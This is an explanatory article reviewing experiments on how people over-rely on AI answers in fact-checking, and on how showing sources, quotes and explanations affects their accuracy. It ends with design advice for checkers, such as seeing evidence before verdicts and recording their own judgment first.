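Links to sources can help people resist a wrong answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 308 people each answered eight difficult yes-or-no style questions with an AI's help. The AI was right on half of them. The researchers varied whether its answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

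| Added to the AI's answer | People's accuracy when the AI was right | People's accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Accuracy was so low when the AI was wrong partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong on their own. Links helped whether the AI was right or wrong, but when it was wrong and gave no explanation, they added 30 seconds to the average task. Adding an explanation as well removed most of the links' benefit on wrong answers.

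People opened at least one source in only about a quarter of the cases where the AI provided them, and 189 of the 308 people never opened any. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. People who chose to open sources may have been more careful anyway, so the sources may not explain all of the difference.

Three of the 12 wrong explanations also contained contradictions. In one, the AI claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. People were right 30.3% of the time when a wrong explanation contained a contradiction, compared with 16.7% when it was consistent. With only three such explanations, the difference may partly reflect the particular questions. Still, an AI that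 lists claims could help checkers by marking pairs that cannot both be true.

Explanations don't always increase over-reliance. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people claims from professional fact-checking sites, an AI's verdict on each, and two evidence documents they could open on the same screen. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty. People accepted wrong verdicts 39.5% of the time with the verdict explanation, 32.1% with the uncertainty explanation and 35.5% with neither. These differences were not significant.

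Easy access to the evidence may explain the difference. In this experiment, 64% of people opened both documents for every claim, far more than clicked on links in Kim and colleagues' study. But explanations still discouraged checking. People opened all the evidence 83% of the time without an explanation and 55–57% with one.

Warren and colleagues asked participants whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. This choice may also have protected participants, because those with doubts did not have to decide whether the claim was true. Overseers could have the same option. It would suit the doctor when she finds an old price list and can't tell whether the price has changed, though someone would have to do the extra research.

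The researchers did not name the sources of the evidence, and some people judged its reliability by whether it contained statistics. That habit would mislead an overseer checking the hospital answer, which gives precise survival figures.

### What to show a checker, and when

These experiments favour showing people evidence before conclusions. The checker should see short quotes, each with its source named, on the same screen as the claim, because most people don't follow links. She should also be able to open the full document, which she may need when a quote lacks context or a claim summarises a long passage.

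The AI should hold back its explanations and verdicts at first. Irons and colleagues link their results to older automation research, which found that automating the search for information often helps people, while automating the decision can make them worse at noticing errors. Confidence scores seem more useful for choosing which claims people should check than for showing to people as they check.

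The list of claims is harder to assess, because none of these experiments tested it without verdicts or explanations. Good programs rarely misstate an answer when they extract its claims, so a list alone seems unlikely to mislead a checker the way a wrong verdict can. It could help her notice the price among nine other claims, as long as she also sees the full answer.

According to *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), professional fact-checkers want, along with a verdict, an explanation they can verify that names the evidence and states what is uncertain or missing. For the hospital answer, a note that the AI had found no trial showing fewer deaths would be more useful than another paragraph defending the survival figures.

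Quotes chosen by an AI can still mislead. In the ChatGPT study, the ten Wikipedia passages were missing some of the evidence needed for 18.5% of the claims, and people were less accurate on those claims. If an AI searches only the test manufacturer's website, every quote it gives the doctor may be genuine and still favour the test. She can reduce this risk by running at least one search of her own.

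Showing verdicts makes more sense when speed matters and missed errors do little harm. If the AI is much more accurate than the checker, following its advice may also give the best average result, though the checker then adds little. In the DeepMind experiments, people with AI help were less accurate than the AI alone across the full set of sentences. People beat the AI's accuracy only when they took over the cases it was unsure about.

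A checker can keep her judgment more independent by recording her own verdict before she sees the AI's. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which making people decide first reduced over-reliance. None of the experiments described here tested this with a list of claims, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Deciding first would also take longer, because the checker could no longer start from the AI's verdict.

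The DeepMind figures give a rough idea of what the doctor would gain. Suppose the AI judges 90 of 100 claims correctly, and the doctor judges all 100 from quotes before seeing its verdicts. She is right on 79% of the claims the AI got right and 64% of those it got wrong. They will disagree on about 25 claims. The AI will be wrong on about 6 of these, and the doctor will be wrong on the other 19.

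She can catch about 6 of the AI's 10 errors by carefully rechecking the 25 claims on which they disagree, but she will catch none if she notices that the AI is usually right in these cases and always defers to it. Comparing verdicts won't reveal the other 4 errors, because she and the AI agree on them. To find those, she would have to recheck some of the claims they agreed on, using evidence the AI did not choose.
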